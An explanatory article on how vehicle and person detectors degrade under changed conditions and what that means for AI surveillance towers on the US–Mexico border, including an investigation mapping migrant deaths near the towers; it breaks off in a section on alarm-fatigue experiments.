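Safdar and colleagues took their images from a collection that the US Army's night-vision laboratory released for target-recognition research. The Army filmed vehicles and pedestrians in a desert, by day and by night, at distances from 1 to 5 km in steps of 500 metres. Each vehicle drove round a 100-metre circle at 10 miles an hour for one minute, so the camera filmed it from every side. Safdar and colleagues used four classes of vehicle, which were a T-72 tank, one other armoured vehicle, a pickup truck and an SUV. They left out the pedestrians, and the collection lists no animals.

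Training starts with labelled frames, each with a box around the vehicle and the name of its class. The network has about seven million adjustable numbers, which start at random values. It predicts boxes and classes for a batch of frames. The training software measures how far these predictions are from the labels, then shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. YOLOatr went through its training set 100 times. The software also flipped and shifted the frames, changed their brightness and pasted vehicles from one into another, which makes it harder for the network to succeed by memorising particular frames.

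A proposed box is scored as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is usually measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the usual pass mark is 0.5. This is strict for small objects. If the true box is 10 pixels square and a proposed box of the same size sits 4 pixels to one side, the overlap is 0.43 and the detection fails. The same 4-pixel error with boxes 100 pixels square gives an overlap of 0.92.

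Researchers then vary the alert threshold and plot precision against the hit rate, which they call recall. The area under that curve is the average precision for one class, and its mean over all classes is the mAP, the main score in most detection papers. The mAP summarises performance over every possible threshold, but a border force has to choose one, so an mAP of 99% doesn't mean that the detector finds 99% of targets.

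### Half a kilometre further away

Safdar and colleagues trained YOLOatr on 8,064 images taken at 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 km. It reached a mean average precision of 99.6% on 2,304 other images from the same distances, but 37.7% on 2,880 images from 3.0 km. At 3.0 km it found 44% of the vehicles, and about half of its detections were correct. The unmodified YOLOv5 fell further, from 99.4% to 26.3%.

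A vehicle at 3.0 km appears a sixth narrower than at 2.5 km and covers about 31% fewer pixels. The training images included a much larger range of sizes, since a vehicle at 1.0 km appears two and a half times as wide as one at 2.5 km, so size is unlikely to explain the whole collapse. Safdar and colleagues point out that the background also changes with distance and that the vehicle loses visible structure, but they did not test these causes separately.

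The 99.6% figure probably overstates the detector's ability too. The Army's collection has one daytime and one night-time video of each vehicle at each distance, so the test frames at distances used in training must come from the same one-minute videos as the training frames. At 10 miles an hour, a vehicle moves only about 15 centimetres between frames, so a network can do well on such a test by remembering the video, which does not help it detect new vehicles on other days.

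The loss at 3.0 km also varied by vehicle. Average precision was still 62.2% for the tank, but fell to 39.3% for the SUV and 16.3% for the pickup. Safdar and colleagues attribute the tank's better result to its size and stronger heat signature, but a border force is far more likely to be looking for a pickup than a tank.

An engineer who knew that a camera had to work at 3 km would train its detector at that distance, but the experiment is still a useful example of what an unplanned change can do. Some designs cope with such changes far better than others. Safdar and colleagues compare their detector, YOLOatr, with earlier ones that only had to find vehicles, not identify their type. After training at 4.0 and 4.5 km, an older YOLO version scored 95.9% at those distances and 3.5% at 5.0 km. At 5.0 km, YOLOatr scored between 73% and 78%, and MTINet, which detects movement across several video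 frames, scored 95%. Detection by movement seems to work better than detection by appearance when the distance changes, but a detector that relies on movement will struggle with a person who stops walking.

### Near-perfect scores on MSTAR

Radar researchers had a similar experience with MSTAR, a collection of 14,557 airborne radar images of military vehicles from the mid-1990s. Each image is a small cut-out of one vehicle, so the classifier only has to name the vehicle, not find it. In the standard test, the viewing conditions are nearly the same as in training.

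In a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, scores on that test rose from 90% for a 2001 method to 99.13% for a 2016 neural network and 99.95% for a 2025 one. Between 2016 and 2025, the gain was about eight fewer errors per thousand images. Zhou and colleagues say that such figures often reflect tuning to the dataset more than practical ability.

Classifiers trained under the standard conditions often do worse when the radar looks down at a different angle, the sensor changes, or the vehicle has a different configuration. Radar images are especially sensitive to such changes because a vehicle appears in them largely as a pattern of bright points, where its surfaces and corners reflect the signal straight back. A slight turn of the vehicle or a small change in the radar's downward angle can dim some of these points and brighten others, so two images of the same tank may differ more than images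 of two different vehicles.

A classifier can also learn to rely on the background. If a radar aircraft records every tank on one field and every lorry on another, a network can identify the vehicle by recognising the field. It will score well as long as the test images show the same fields. In 2023 Weijie Li and colleagues calculated how much each region of an MSTAR image contributed to several networks' classifications, and found that both the vehicle and the ground around it contributed. A network that relies partly on familiar ground loses those cues when it is used somewhere else.

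Zhou and colleagues list many problems that remain unsolved after fifty years of research. Vegetation and buildings hide targets or resemble them. Labelled images are expensive, and common vehicles greatly outnumber rare ones in the collections. Most classifiers can choose only from a fixed list of classes, and few reliably flag objects unlike anything in their training data. Researchers have not systematically tested how detectors generalise to bad weather, partly hidden targets and targets whose shape has changed, and many don't publish the code that would let others check. Larger collections may help with some of these problems. ATRNet-STAR, from 2026, has 194,324 radar images of 40 vehicle types, about thirteen times as many images as MSTAR. But a larger collection leads to a harder test only if researchers keep some of its places and conditions out of the training set.

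### From false pixels to alarms

Safdar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse YOLOatr's false-alarm rate. Researchers who work on very small infrared targets usually report one, but they calculate it per pixel. Their networks mark every pixel as target or background, and the rate is the share of background pixels marked as target. *SANet* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 2.80, 11.52 and 11.88 per million on three public image collections.

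Suppose a thermal camera has a 640 × 512 image, a frame rate of 30 a second and a false-alarm rate of 10 pixels in a million. Then

640 × 512 × 10/1,000,000 ≈ 3.3 false pixels per frame

3.3 × 30 ≈ 98 false pixels per second

That is about 8.5 million false pixels a day from one camera. The operator sees far fewer alarms because the software processes the pixels further before alerting anyone.

Clustering first joins neighbouring pixels into one object, as in video motion detection, so a warm rock that covers 30 pixels counts once. Tracking then drops any object that does not reappear in a plausible place in later frames, which is very effective against random noise. If each frame contains one false cluster at a random position, and the tracker requires the next one to fall within a square of 10 × 10 pixels, the chance of a match is 100 in 327,680, or about 0.03%. Over the 2.6 million frames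 of a day, this would happen about 790 times. If the tracker requires such matches across three consecutive frames, it would happen about once every four days.

Unlike random noise, a warm rock or a cow appears in nearly the same place in every frame and passes the test each time. The tracker can filter out the rock because it never moves, but this doesn't work for a walking cow. The number of alarms per day therefore depends mainly on how many lasting, moving, target-like objects cross the view, and the false-pixel rate gives almost no information about that. An average of 3.3 false pixels per frame could come from continuous flicker that the tracker removes completely, or from a herd of cattle that fills a few hundred pixels for ten minutes every evening.

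The false-alarm rate also varies from one collection of scenes to another. In *FSGNet*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a related design separately on four collections and got rates from 4.89 to 21.95 per million. RPCANet, an older network in the same comparison, had rates from 32 to more than 350 per million. Each network was trained on images from the same collection used to test it, so these differences arose even without a change of scene after training. Finding the number of alarms per day at a particular tower requires running the complete system there, with clustering and tracking switched on, and counting the alarms through different weather and seasons.

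### Empty scenes and unfamiliar ones

Most frames from a border camera contain no intruder, while the videos used to score YOLOatr each feature a vehicle. Precision will therefore be lower in the field than on such videos, even if the detector behaves the same way.

*Anomaly-Aware YOLO* (Ciocarlan, Le Hégarat-Mascle and Lefebvre, 2025) includes a small demonstration of why tests need empty scenes. It compares two detectors on four mobile phone pictures of the sky, two with a drone and two without. The paper's own detector found the drone in both pictures and raised no false alarms. EFLNet, a larger detector with excellent scores on the standard infrared benchmarks, had trouble finding the drone and produced numerous false alarms, some on trees and one in a patch of empty sky. Four photographs are too few to establish an error rate, and both detectors were trained on infrared images. Still,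 a test containing only scenes with targets could not have shown how EFLNet behaves on empty ones.

The detector of Ciocarlan and colleagues treats a small target as a departure from the background, because any training set contains plenty of background but few targets. For each location in the image, the network produces eight numbers, which training pushes towards zero where there is only background. The software adds them and calculates how probable a sum that large would be if only background were present. The lower this probability, the higher the target score.

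In one of the more informative recent tests of distribution shift, Ciocarlan and colleagues trained detectors on SIRST, a collection of 427 infrared images, and tested them on IRSTD-1k, a more difficult collection of 1,000. The table gives the results as F1 scores, which combine precision and the hit rate and are high only if both are high. The bottom row is derived from the gaps they report.

| Training and test images | Plain YOLOv7-tiny | Same network with the anomaly test |
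|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on SIRST | 96.3 | 97.9 |
| Trained and tested on IRSTD-1k | 85.3 | 92.5 |
| Trained on SIRST, tested on IRSTD-1k | about 72.6 | about 85.1 |

The two detectors score almost the same in the table's first row but are 12.5 points apart on the unfamiliar collection, so a buyer who saw only the first row would think them nearly equal. The plain network's score falls from 96.3 to 72.6 for two reasons. About 11 points of the drop come from the second collection being harder, since the network loses that much even when trained on that collection. The other 13 or so come from training on a different collection. Part of this second loss may be due to the size of SIRST, which has fewer than half as many training images.

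Still images from two research collections are easier for a detector than conditions at a border, and they cannot show how well it works with a dirty lens, in a new season or on a camera that shakes in the wind. Researchers usually simulate poor conditions by adding noise to the images, which can also reveal differences between detectors that otherwise perform alike. In Zhang and colleagues' noise tests for FSGNet, two older networks outlined targets about equally well under light noise, with overlap scores of 67% and 65%. Under heavy noise, the first network's score fell to 62% and the second's to 44%.

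### Confident and wrong

A classifier's score looks like a probability but may not be one, and the base rate is only one of the reasons. Many classifiers give each class a raw score and then convert the raw scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose the classes are tank, armoured car, pickup and SUV, and an object's raw scores are 4, 1, 0 and 0. The standard conversion gives "tank" 92%. If the raw scores are −6, −9, −10 and −10, the object fits all four classes badly, but "tank" still gets 92% because the conversion uses only the differences between the scores. A tractor can therefore be classified as a tank with high confidence because it resembles the other three classes even less.

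Detectors such as YOLO also score whether any object is present, which lets them reject some of these cases. But the network learned that score from the same training images, so the same shift can make it unreliable.

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the objects it scores at 90% really belong to the class. Engineers can check this by grouping test results by score and counting the correct ones in each group, and they can scale the scores down if they are too high. This correction holds for conditions like those of the test. If only the base rate changes, a known formula can correct the probabilities, but no formula can do so if the objects look different, because nobody knows in advance how the network will respond to them.

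In December 2021, the news site Defense One reported a well-known example from Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer. Developers of an experimental target-recognition algorithm first gave it data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slanting angle. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked down almost vertically at several missiles. Simpson said the algorithm was right perhaps 25% of the time, while its confidence was about 90%. An operator who trusted those scores would have expected about 10 errors in every 100 identifications and got about 75.

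This is an official's spoken account, with round numbers, of software that is now at least five years old. The sensor, the angle and the number of targets all changed together, so the account can't show which change caused the poor performance. But it shows why a rule such as "alert the operator only above 90%" gives little protection when conditions change. Zhou and colleagues still list the mismatch between confidence and accuracy among the problems for future research, along with the need for methods that would let a classifier flag objects outside its training data.

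### How an intruder goes unnoticed

Distribution shift can cause either kind of error, but the misses are harder to notice. Hot weather is a common cause of misses in thermal images. A person stands out on a cold night because skin and clothing are warmer than the ground. When the ground warms to nearly the same temperature, the contrast shrinks, and a network trained on bright figures against dark backgrounds may score a faint one below the threshold.

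Distance has a similar effect. A thermal camera 640 pixels wide with a 10-degree field of view covers about 350 metres at a range of 2 km, so each pixel spans roughly 55 centimetres. A standing person is then about one pixel wide and three high. YOLO networks normally make their finest predictions on a grid with cells 8 pixels across, so the person fills only a small part of one cell. Safdar and colleagues added a finer grid to YOLOatr for this reason. Yang and colleagues point out that networks also recognise many objects partly from their surroundings, such as a boat from the water around it, and that a long-range infrared image with a dim background offers little such context.

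Bushes, walls and folds in the ground hide part of a person, and the visible part may not resemble the whole figures in the training set. Each gap can also break the track, so the tracker has to start again and may never collect enough frames for an alert. People also appear in forms that the training images lack. For example, if the software has to classify a rider and horse together as either a person or an animal, and labels them "animal", it raises no alert even though it has detected the rider. Reports on the towers along the US–Mexico border describe people classified as cattle, and birds and drones can be equally hard to tell apart.

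A design that handles one shift well can fail in another. The anomaly test of Ciocarlan and colleagues works because targets are small and rare. On aerial images with large and numerous objects, it found too few of them because they no longer stood out from the background. Deception adds to these difficulties, because an adversary may deliberately choose conditions that the training data did not cover, while weather and cattle produce them only by chance. Zhou and colleagues list camouflage, electronic interference and inputs designed to mislead a classifier among the open problems.

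Retraining on local images is the obvious remedy, especially for a fixed tower, whose camera looks at the same ground every day. But the easiest images to collect are those that raised alerts, because operators have already looked at them and can label false alarms such as cows. A network retrained only on these images will probably raise fewer false alarms, and the force may reasonably conclude that it has improved. The new training set doesn't include the people the network missed, because nobody knew they were there. Collecting examples of missed people requires staging crossings or reviewing hours of footage in which the software reported nothing.

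## AI surveillance towers on the US–Mexico border

CBP has about 800 surveillance towers, and on the newer ones a classifier does the first sorting. In Reason's *Homeland Security Is Spending $1 Billion on 'Autonomous' Border Surveillance Towers* (2026), Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) says that no study has been able to show that the towers are effective. In September 2026, MIT Technology Review and the news site Times of San Diego published an analysis that mapped where people had died after crossing the border and identified which of those places were within range of a tower.

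### From radar contact to alert

The best-known autonomous tower is the Sentry, from the defence company Anduril. It is a mast about 30 feet high with a radar and a camera. According to Axios's *U.S. deploys AI in "virtual border wall"* (2023), the new towers run on solar power, and workers can put one up in a few hours without drilling or concrete, so CBP can easily move it.

Anduril's software, Lattice, links radar contacts into a track, classifies the object in the camera image and sends an alert. An agent then decides whether to investigate. Popular Science's *A Texas town approved an AI-powered sentry tower for border security* lists the classes as human, animal and vehicle. Big Bend Sentinel's *Border Patrol installs new surveillance towers in Big Bend region* (2021) adds birds and incoming cruise missiles.

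Privacy International's *Anduril surveillance towers line up along US-Mexico border* quotes a Guardian report that the Sentry's cameras can detect a human from 2.8 km, slightly farther than the 1.5 miles given in Defense Daily. A person who walks straight past the mast at 3 miles an hour spends about an hour within 1.5 miles of it, so the camera can return to them many times. If the classifier recognised a walker in only half of its looks, and each look were independent, the chance of it missing the walker ten times in a row would be about one in a thousand. A miss therefore usually has a lasting cause, such as a hill in the way, a broken camera or a shape that the classifier gets wrong every time.

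The system can also lose a person it has been tracking. When someone walks behind a ridge or out of one tower's range, the software has to match the next radar contact to the same person or start a new track. Agents already on their way may then not know the person's current position.

Older towers had cameras but no classifier. The Intercept (2023) reported that they relied largely on human operators to monitor the pictures, so a person went unnoticed if nobody was looking at the right one. Automation lets the same staff cover far more ground, but agents have little reason to open a picture unless the software raises an alert, so nobody is likely to catch what the classifier misses.

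Anduril has argued that its towers improve with use. Its chief revenue officer, Matt Steckman, said in *A 10 Million Scarecrow* (2021) that the software would make the tower increasingly efficient at detecting migrants. It is plausible that the towers will raise fewer false alarms over time, since agents can label them, but less plausible that they will miss fewer migrants, since misses seldom reach the training data.

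### Matching deaths to towers

The investigation took 15 months. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest on the news site Newsroom America, describes how the reporters built their list of deaths. They took more than 1,700 Arizona cases from Humane Borders, a group that maintains water stations in the desert, and nearly 1,000 from No More Deaths, an advocacy group whose records cover California, New Mexico and a few counties in Arizona and Texas. Texas doesn't publish records of these deaths statewide, so the reporters asked sheriffs in 17 counties for their files. Fourteen sent usable files, totalling more than 4,000 pages, which added over 1,500 cases. After the reporters excluded deaths without a precise enough location, nearly 4,000 remained.

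The researchers started with EFF's public database of nearly 600 towers and checked every position on satellite images. They then counted the deaths within each tower's advertised range.

*Media Monitor* reports more than 1,050 deaths within range of the towers between 2015 and early 2026, roughly a quarter of the deaths mapped. Nearly two thirds of the towers had at least one death within range. More than 110 of the deaths have occurred since 2021 near Anduril's autonomous towers. Others occurred near towers from Elbit Systems and General Dynamics, the other main suppliers.

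A death is evidence against a tower only if the tower was already standing when the person died. CBP doesn't publish a comprehensive map of its towers, so the reporters spent months looking for the first satellite image of each one to estimate when it was installed. Greg Hess, the medical examiner of Pima County, Arizona, advised them on how to estimate a date of death from the state of the remains. Both dates are therefore approximate. If an image from March shows bare ground, the next one, from June, shows a tower, and the remains suggest a death in April or May, the images can't establish whether the tower was there when the person died.

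The reporters also estimated whether terrain blocked the view. Such an analysis draws a straight line from the camera to the place of death and uses a map of ground heights to check whether any land rises above the line. If the camera is 10 metres up and a person 1.7 metres tall stands 1.6 km away on level ground, the line is almost 6 metres above the ground at the halfway point, so only a sizeable ridge would interrupt it. But 100 metres in front of the person, the line is only 2.2 metres above the ground, or 0.9 metres if the person lies down. A low bank or a large bush there is enough to hide someone, and a map of ground heights may leave out both.

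Some towers had a clear view of only about 10% of their stated area, but most of the deaths occurred outside blind spots. In a separate count around Otay Mountain, a heavily watched wilderness east of San Diego, the Times of San Diego found at least 138 cases since 2022 in which remains lay within range of a tower. MIT Technology Review estimated that more than half of those places were in clear view of a camera, according to *Media Monitor*.

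One of the people who died there was Graciela Gómez Hernández, a 30-year-old Mexican woman whose death is the subject of Perlmutter (2026), *She died at the San Diego border*. She crossed on 14 September 2025 and sent her family voice messages as she walked. In the last one, that afternoon, she said she could not go on. Searchers collected her remains about two weeks later. A General Dynamics tower stood one mile from where she died, and an Anduril tower stood 1.4 miles away on the far side of a hill. That spot was within the Anduril tower's advertised range as well, although the hill probably blocked its view.

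The total of 1,050 is too low as a count of deaths near towers. EFF has located only about three quarters of the towers that CBP operates, some Texas counties sent nothing usable, and many bodies lie in places that nobody visits. Official figures would not correct the undercount. No More Deaths' *US-Mexico Border Death Map and Database* (2025) lists between 20% and 40% more deaths than CBP does, depending on the sector, and CBP has not released its data since 2023, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Border deaths persist even as fewer cross*. But the total overstates how many people a working tower should have detected, because it includes those who died behind hills, out of the towers' view.

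### The death of José Morales Bernal

José Morales Bernal crossed into southern New Mexico on 8 April 2024, the day before his 32nd birthday. He was within range of three newly installed Anduril towers. O'Donnell and Guo (2026) write in *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* that his crossing should have triggered a chain of alerts and human responses.

Workers at a nearby landfill noticed him that morning but called the Border Patrol only hours later, after they found him lying motionless on the sand, according to VirasoroVirtual's *Torres de vigilancia con IA en la frontera de EE.UU* (2026), a Spanish-language retelling. Agents arrived 45 minutes after the call, and by then he was dead. The autopsy gave the cause as environmental exposure.

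The closest tower was 360 feet (about 110 metres) away. VirasoroVirtual gives the distance as 360 metres, but two separate summaries in *Media Monitor* give it in feet. At 360 feet, a person appears 22 times as tall in the picture as at 1.5 miles, so whatever went wrong on the last stretch of his walk, he was large enough for the camera to resolve.

The public record leaves several explanations open. The tower may have been out of order, or its camera may have been following something else. The classifier may have given him the wrong label. Or the software may have worked, and either no agent answered the alert or an agent opened the picture and took him for someone from the landfill. People on foot must be common there, and a classifier that recognises "human" cannot tell a worker from a man who has just crossed the border.

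A tower that classifies objects only as human, animal or vehicle also can't tell that a man is in danger. The landfill workers couldn't tell either. They saw him hours before anybody called for help, probably because a man walking through the desert in the morning doesn't look like an emergency. Preventing his death would have required either sending a patrol to every person on foot or some sign that he was in trouble.

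VirasoroVirtual reports that 18 other people died that year in the same stretch of desert, within range of the same three towers. That many deaths are harder to attribute to bad luck than a single one. They are a good reason for CBP to check what the towers recorded, though they don't identify the step that failed.

Two other cases near autonomous towers raise the same problem. In one, two brothers had walked for more than a kilometre within range of two towers when one of them, aged 30, began to struggle for breath. His brother dragged him into the shade. Agents came only when the brother waved at a helicopter, and by then the 30-year-old was dead. In the other case, a 24-year-old woman died at a spot that, according to the terrain analysis, was in clear view of an Anduril tower. Her body lay there for weeks until agents on patrol came across it.

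### What agents say went wrong

The reporters interviewed more than 45 people, including current and former agents, officials and medical examiners. The table lists the failures they learned about, sorted by step.

| Step | Reported failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| View | Terrain hides much of the ground around some towers | Reporters' terrain analysis |
| Equipment | About a third of one group of towers did not work properly in 2024 | Leaked Border Patrol memo |
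| Classifier | Groups of people labelled as cattle; no alert for rafts under tarpaulins | Agents' accounts |
| Operator | Too few agents for the number of screens | Agents' accounts |
| Response | Alerts unanswered; help that arrived too late | Agents' accounts and individual cases |

Mistaking a group of people for cattle is a serious error because a single wrong label can hide the whole group. It may happen when people walk close together far from the camera and merge into one broad, slow-moving shape, but neither CBP nor Anduril has confirmed a cause. The error also tends to last, since the group looks much the same from one minute to the next.

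Uno TV's *EE. UU. gasta miles de millones en vigilancia fronteriza* reports that several agents estimated that the towers missed 10 to 15% of the events they should have detected in the early years. The agents were estimating from memory. They could know about a miss only if something else revealed it, such as footprints or another camera, so their estimate leaves out crossings that left no trace, which would make it too low. But people also remember striking failures better than routine successes, which would make it too high. The estimate therefore does not establish a hit rate of 85 to 90%, and it does not cover the current software.

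ArcaMax, a news syndicator, reports that an internal Border Patrol memo, leaked in 2024, rated a third of the towers ineffective. A government official blamed outdated equipment and outstanding repairs. The contractor GDIT, part of General Dynamics, replied that its contract didn't cover monitoring and maintaining the towers.

A failure on that scale matters more than most differences between classifiers. If a third of the towers in a network are out and crossings are spread evenly among them, a classifier with a hit rate of 95% detects only about 63% of the people who pass. Agents may not notice the failure, because a broken tower produces no alerts, just like a working tower when nobody is crossing. The failure also makes the investigation's map harder to interpret, because the map records where towers stood but not whether they were working on the day someone died.

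Detection does not guarantee help, either. Uno TV describes rescues that failed even though a camera operator had watched migrants fall into a river, or volunteers had given the authorities the coordinates of lost people whom searchers later found dead. Agents also told the reporters that they were stretched too thin to respond to every alert.

How quickly agents need to respond to an alert depends on whether the aim is arrest or rescue. Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier* reports that agents in Arizona estimated they have about three days to catch someone who has reached a town or a waiting vehicle. A patrol that leaves several hours after an alert may therefore still make an arrest, but a delay of a few hours was fatal for Morales. A station that judges its towers by arrests could reasonably consider them successful even while people die of heat within their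 range.

### What a death within range can prove

Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers after delivery and that an incident near a tower doesn't mean the tower missed a detection. It also said that a tower's real coverage depends on terrain, obstacles and privacy limits that CBP sets. The company disputed some of the investigation's data but didn't specify which.

CBP's assistant commissioner for public affairs, Hilton Beckham, said the towers use artificial intelligence to detect and classify people, vehicles and animals and to alert agents. She said CBP evaluates the towers on detection, response coordination, agent safety and mission outcomes. MIT Technology Review considered that neither reply substantively addressed its questions.

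Anduril is right that a death within a tower's range does not prove that the tower missed the person. It may have sent an alert that nobody answered, or one that agents answered without finding the person. A ridge may have blocked the camera's view, or CBP may have barred the camera from viewing that area for privacy reasons. Privacy limits could matter a good deal near towns. EFF's *California Coastal Community Must Reject CBP's AI-Powered Surveillance Tower* (2026) describes a Sentry that CBP wants to install 1.5 miles inland, above most of San Clemente, a city of 62,000.

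The towers are, in CBP's words, "constantly scanning" for movement. Someone who collapses stops producing the moving radar echo that starts the detection sequence, and a dead body cools until it is close to the temperature of the ground. A body that lies unnoticed for weeks is therefore weak evidence of a classifier error. It is more useful to ask whether the tower detected the person walking there, which may have happened days earlier and from another direction.

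The hit rate also can't be calculated from the number of deaths, because nobody has published how many people passed the same towers safely or were caught by agents. Suppose 20,000 people walk past a group of towers with a hit rate of 95%. The towers miss 1,000 of them, and if 1% of those die, there are ten bodies within range. If 1,000 people pass towers with a hit rate of only 50%, and 2% of the 500 missed die, there are also ten bodies. The more than 110 deaths near Anduril's towers since 2021 could have occurred with a good classifier on busy routes or a bad one on quiet routes.

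The share of deaths near towers is also hard to interpret. Miranda Haley of Humane Borders said in KNAU's *Fewer migrants are crossing the Mexico-Arizona border* (2026) that recorded deaths cluster along roads because that is where people reach the bodies. Crews who install and repair towers also need access, so a body near a tower is probably more likely to be recorded than one deep in the mountains. CBP also puts towers where it expects people to cross. Both factors would place recorded deaths near towers even if every tower worked perfectly.

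Alerts and footage could help settle individual cases, but Border Patrol does not disclose which alerts came in around the time of a death, and *Media Monitor* reports that footage typically disappears after 30 days unless someone opens an internal review. No rule requires a review when a person dies near a tower. KNAU notes that most remains are found several months to a year after the death, long after the footage has gone. In Gómez Hernández's case, about two weeks of the 30 days were left. In Morales's case, agents knew the place and date on the day he died, so a check was possible for a month. The public record doesn't show whether anyone checked.

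The investigation can't show that the towers missed a particular person, but CBP can't use that lack of proof as evidence that they didn't. Officials who had overseen border security under the last four presidential administrations told the reporters they believed deaths near the towers were rare or non-existent, but none could cite a government analysis. The map refutes that belief, whatever the cause of each death.

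Even without old footage, CBP could learn much more by comparing the dates and places of deaths with its own tower database, which sources told the reporters it had been able to do since at least 2015. It could also test the towers with staged crossings. Sandia accepts 30 detections in 30 trials as evidence of a 90% hit rate, and CBP would learn more about a tower from even that small a test than from 110 deaths.

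### Fewer crossings and lower precision

Crossings have fallen steeply since the years when most of these deaths occurred. In KJZZ's *U.S.-Mexico border deaths continued even as Border Patrol arrests plummeted* (2026), No More Deaths reports more than 463,000 arrests in the Tucson Sector in 2024 and just over 18,000 in 2026, a fall of about 96%. KNAU's figures for the whole Arizona border are similar, with a fall of 88% in one fiscal year and 61% in the next, or about 95% in total.

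The effect on precision is easiest to calculate with odds, the number of real alerts for each false one:

odds that an alert is real = (hit rate / false-positive rate) × (intruders / harmless objects)

The first fraction depends on the classifier and the second on traffic at the border. If crossings fall 26-fold and nothing else changes, the odds also fall 26-fold. The next table applies this to an invented set of towers with a hit rate of 95%, a false-positive rate of 2% and 50,000 harmless moving objects a day. Each arrest in the Tucson Sector is counted as one crossing within range.

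| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings per day | 1,265 | 49 |
| Real alerts per day | 1,202 | 47 |
| False alerts per day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 55% | 4.5% |

With the same software, an agent who found a border crosser behind one in two alerts in 2024 would now find one behind one in 22. The total number of alerts would also fall by about half, which should help with the complaint about too few staff, provided that CBP doesn't respond by moving staff elsewhere.

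Arrests are only a rough guide to crossings. Many of the people agents arrested in 2024 gave themselves up to ask for asylum, and neither year's count includes people who escaped. The number of people trying to avoid detection may therefore have fallen by much less than 26-fold, in which case precision on remote routes would also have fallen less.

Deaths have fallen far less than arrests. No More Deaths counted 157 deaths in the Tucson Sector in 2024 and 117 in 2026, but the rate rose from about 3 deaths per 10,000 arrests to 65. Part of this increase may be an artefact, because some of the remains found in 2026 belong to migrants who died earlier, when far more were crossing. The removal of 12 Humane Borders water stations may also have contributed to deaths. Joel Smith, the group's operations manager, told KNAU that migrants who used to walk up the Altar Valley now cross the steep Baboquivari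 mountains, where there is less surveillance.

If Smith is right about the reason, towers that work well can contribute to deaths by leading people to avoid a watched valley and cross the mountains beyond it. People who die in those mountains are not among the 1,050. But many agents have also moved into the valley, so the towers' share of the effect is uncertain. According to EFF, Sam Chambers, a researcher at the University of Arizona, has been studying whether tower placement pushes migrants onto more dangerous routes.

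With a precision of 4.5%, an agent who mainly wants to make arrests may decide that most alerts aren't worth a drive. For rescue, though, answering an alert can become more valuable even as precision falls sharply. In the example, alerts fell by more than half between 2024 and 2026, while deaths fell by only a quarter. If the people who died were as likely as anyone else to set off an alert, the chance that a given alert concerned someone who would die rose by more than half.

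### Tripling the number of towers

GAO reported in June 2026 that the Border Patrol had 803 towers in the field and expected to have 2,300 by 2034. Reason magazine gives the current number as 830, but 803 fits the plan, which calls for 1,497 more towers to reach 2,300. By law, all the new towers must be autonomous.

Published costs are hard to reconcile. CBP's tower programme is to receive about $1 billion from the July 2025 spending law, which would be less than $700,000 per tower if spread over 1,497 towers. Yet GAO gives a cost of $1.4 billion for the next 175 towers, or $8 million each. The two sums must cover different things; one may include years of operation. In 2023 the government put the lifetime cost of its tower plans at $6.2 billion. ArcaMax says the 2025 law directs $6 billion to AI towers, but Reason says that amount covers all border surveillance technology.

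More towers would close some gaps in coverage, and where their views overlap, one tower could confirm what another detects. They would also produce more false alarms, because each new tower would have cattle and local traffic in view, without a matching rise in the number of people crossing. Military Times' *A war zone, minus the war* (2026) reports 9,621 encounters on the whole southern border in February 2026, or about 340 a day. If each of those people had passed exactly one tower, the average tower would have had one person to detect every two or three days with 803 towers, or one a week with 2,300.

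MIT Technology Review recommended that CBP audit all deaths near towers, keep better records of migrant deaths, record when a tower leads to an arrest, and investigate each death as a possible surveillance failure. In its reported reply to the magazine's investigation, CBP did not commit to any of these steps.

At least one US representative wants to go further and end the tower programme. Marketplace's *Flaws in AI-powered surveillance tech are costing lives at the southern border* (2026) lists a follow-up article on the proposal, which MIT Technology Review had published by 1 October. A much broader bill from Representative Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, would abolish CBP along with the rest of DHS, as Common Dreams reports in *After Raid of Omar's Home and Latest ICE Shooting, Ramirez Unveils Bill*. CBS News, in *Democratic U.S. rep. for Chicago Delia Ramirez introduces bill to dismantle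 DHS*, gave the bill little chance because Republicans controlled both houses when she introduced it and President Trump was unlikely to sign it.

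## Experiments on how people respond to unreliable alarms

Border Patrol agents blamed unanswered tower alerts on a shortage of staff. Psychologists have studied another possible cause, alarm fatigue after many false alarms, also called the cry-wolf effect. Laboratory experiments have repeatedly produced the effect, often with university students in short sessions. But a study of working air traffic controllers found no sign of it, so the laboratory results may not apply directly to a border control room.

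### Compliance and reliance

An alarm system influences its operator both when it sounds and when it is silent. The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished the operator's responses to these two states in papers from 2001 and 2004. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for it, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting when there is no alert, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. A border agent who opens the camera image after every alert is complying with the system, and one who does paperwork because the tower has sent no alert is relying on it.

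False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because the operator learns that an alarm is weak evidence of an intrusion. Misses occur when the alarm is silent, so an operator who learns of them should trust the silence less and spend more time watching the raw picture, leaving less time for other work.

An ideal operator's compliance would depend only on precision, and their reliance only on how often silence is correct. In the first section's example, precision was 4.5%, while only about one in 20,000 of the objects that raised no alert was an intruder. Even an ideal operator would therefore doubt the alerts and trust the silence. A real border operator may trust the silence too much, because most misses are never discovered.

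### A test with 32 students

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether misses and false alarms each affect only their own kind of response. They paid 32 students at the University of Illinois to hold a drifting ball on target with a joystick and, at the same time, press a key when a gauge left its permitted range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, so checking it took some mental arithmetic.

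After 20 practice trials, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and a gauge failed in half of them. One group worked without help. In the other three, an aid announced failures in a synthetic voice, and the students knew beforehand whether it was perfect, gave false alarms or missed failures. Each imperfect aid was right on 48 of the 80 trials (60%).

| Aid | Failures announced (of 40) | False alarms (in 40 normal trials) | Students' detection score | Time to report a failure |
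|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
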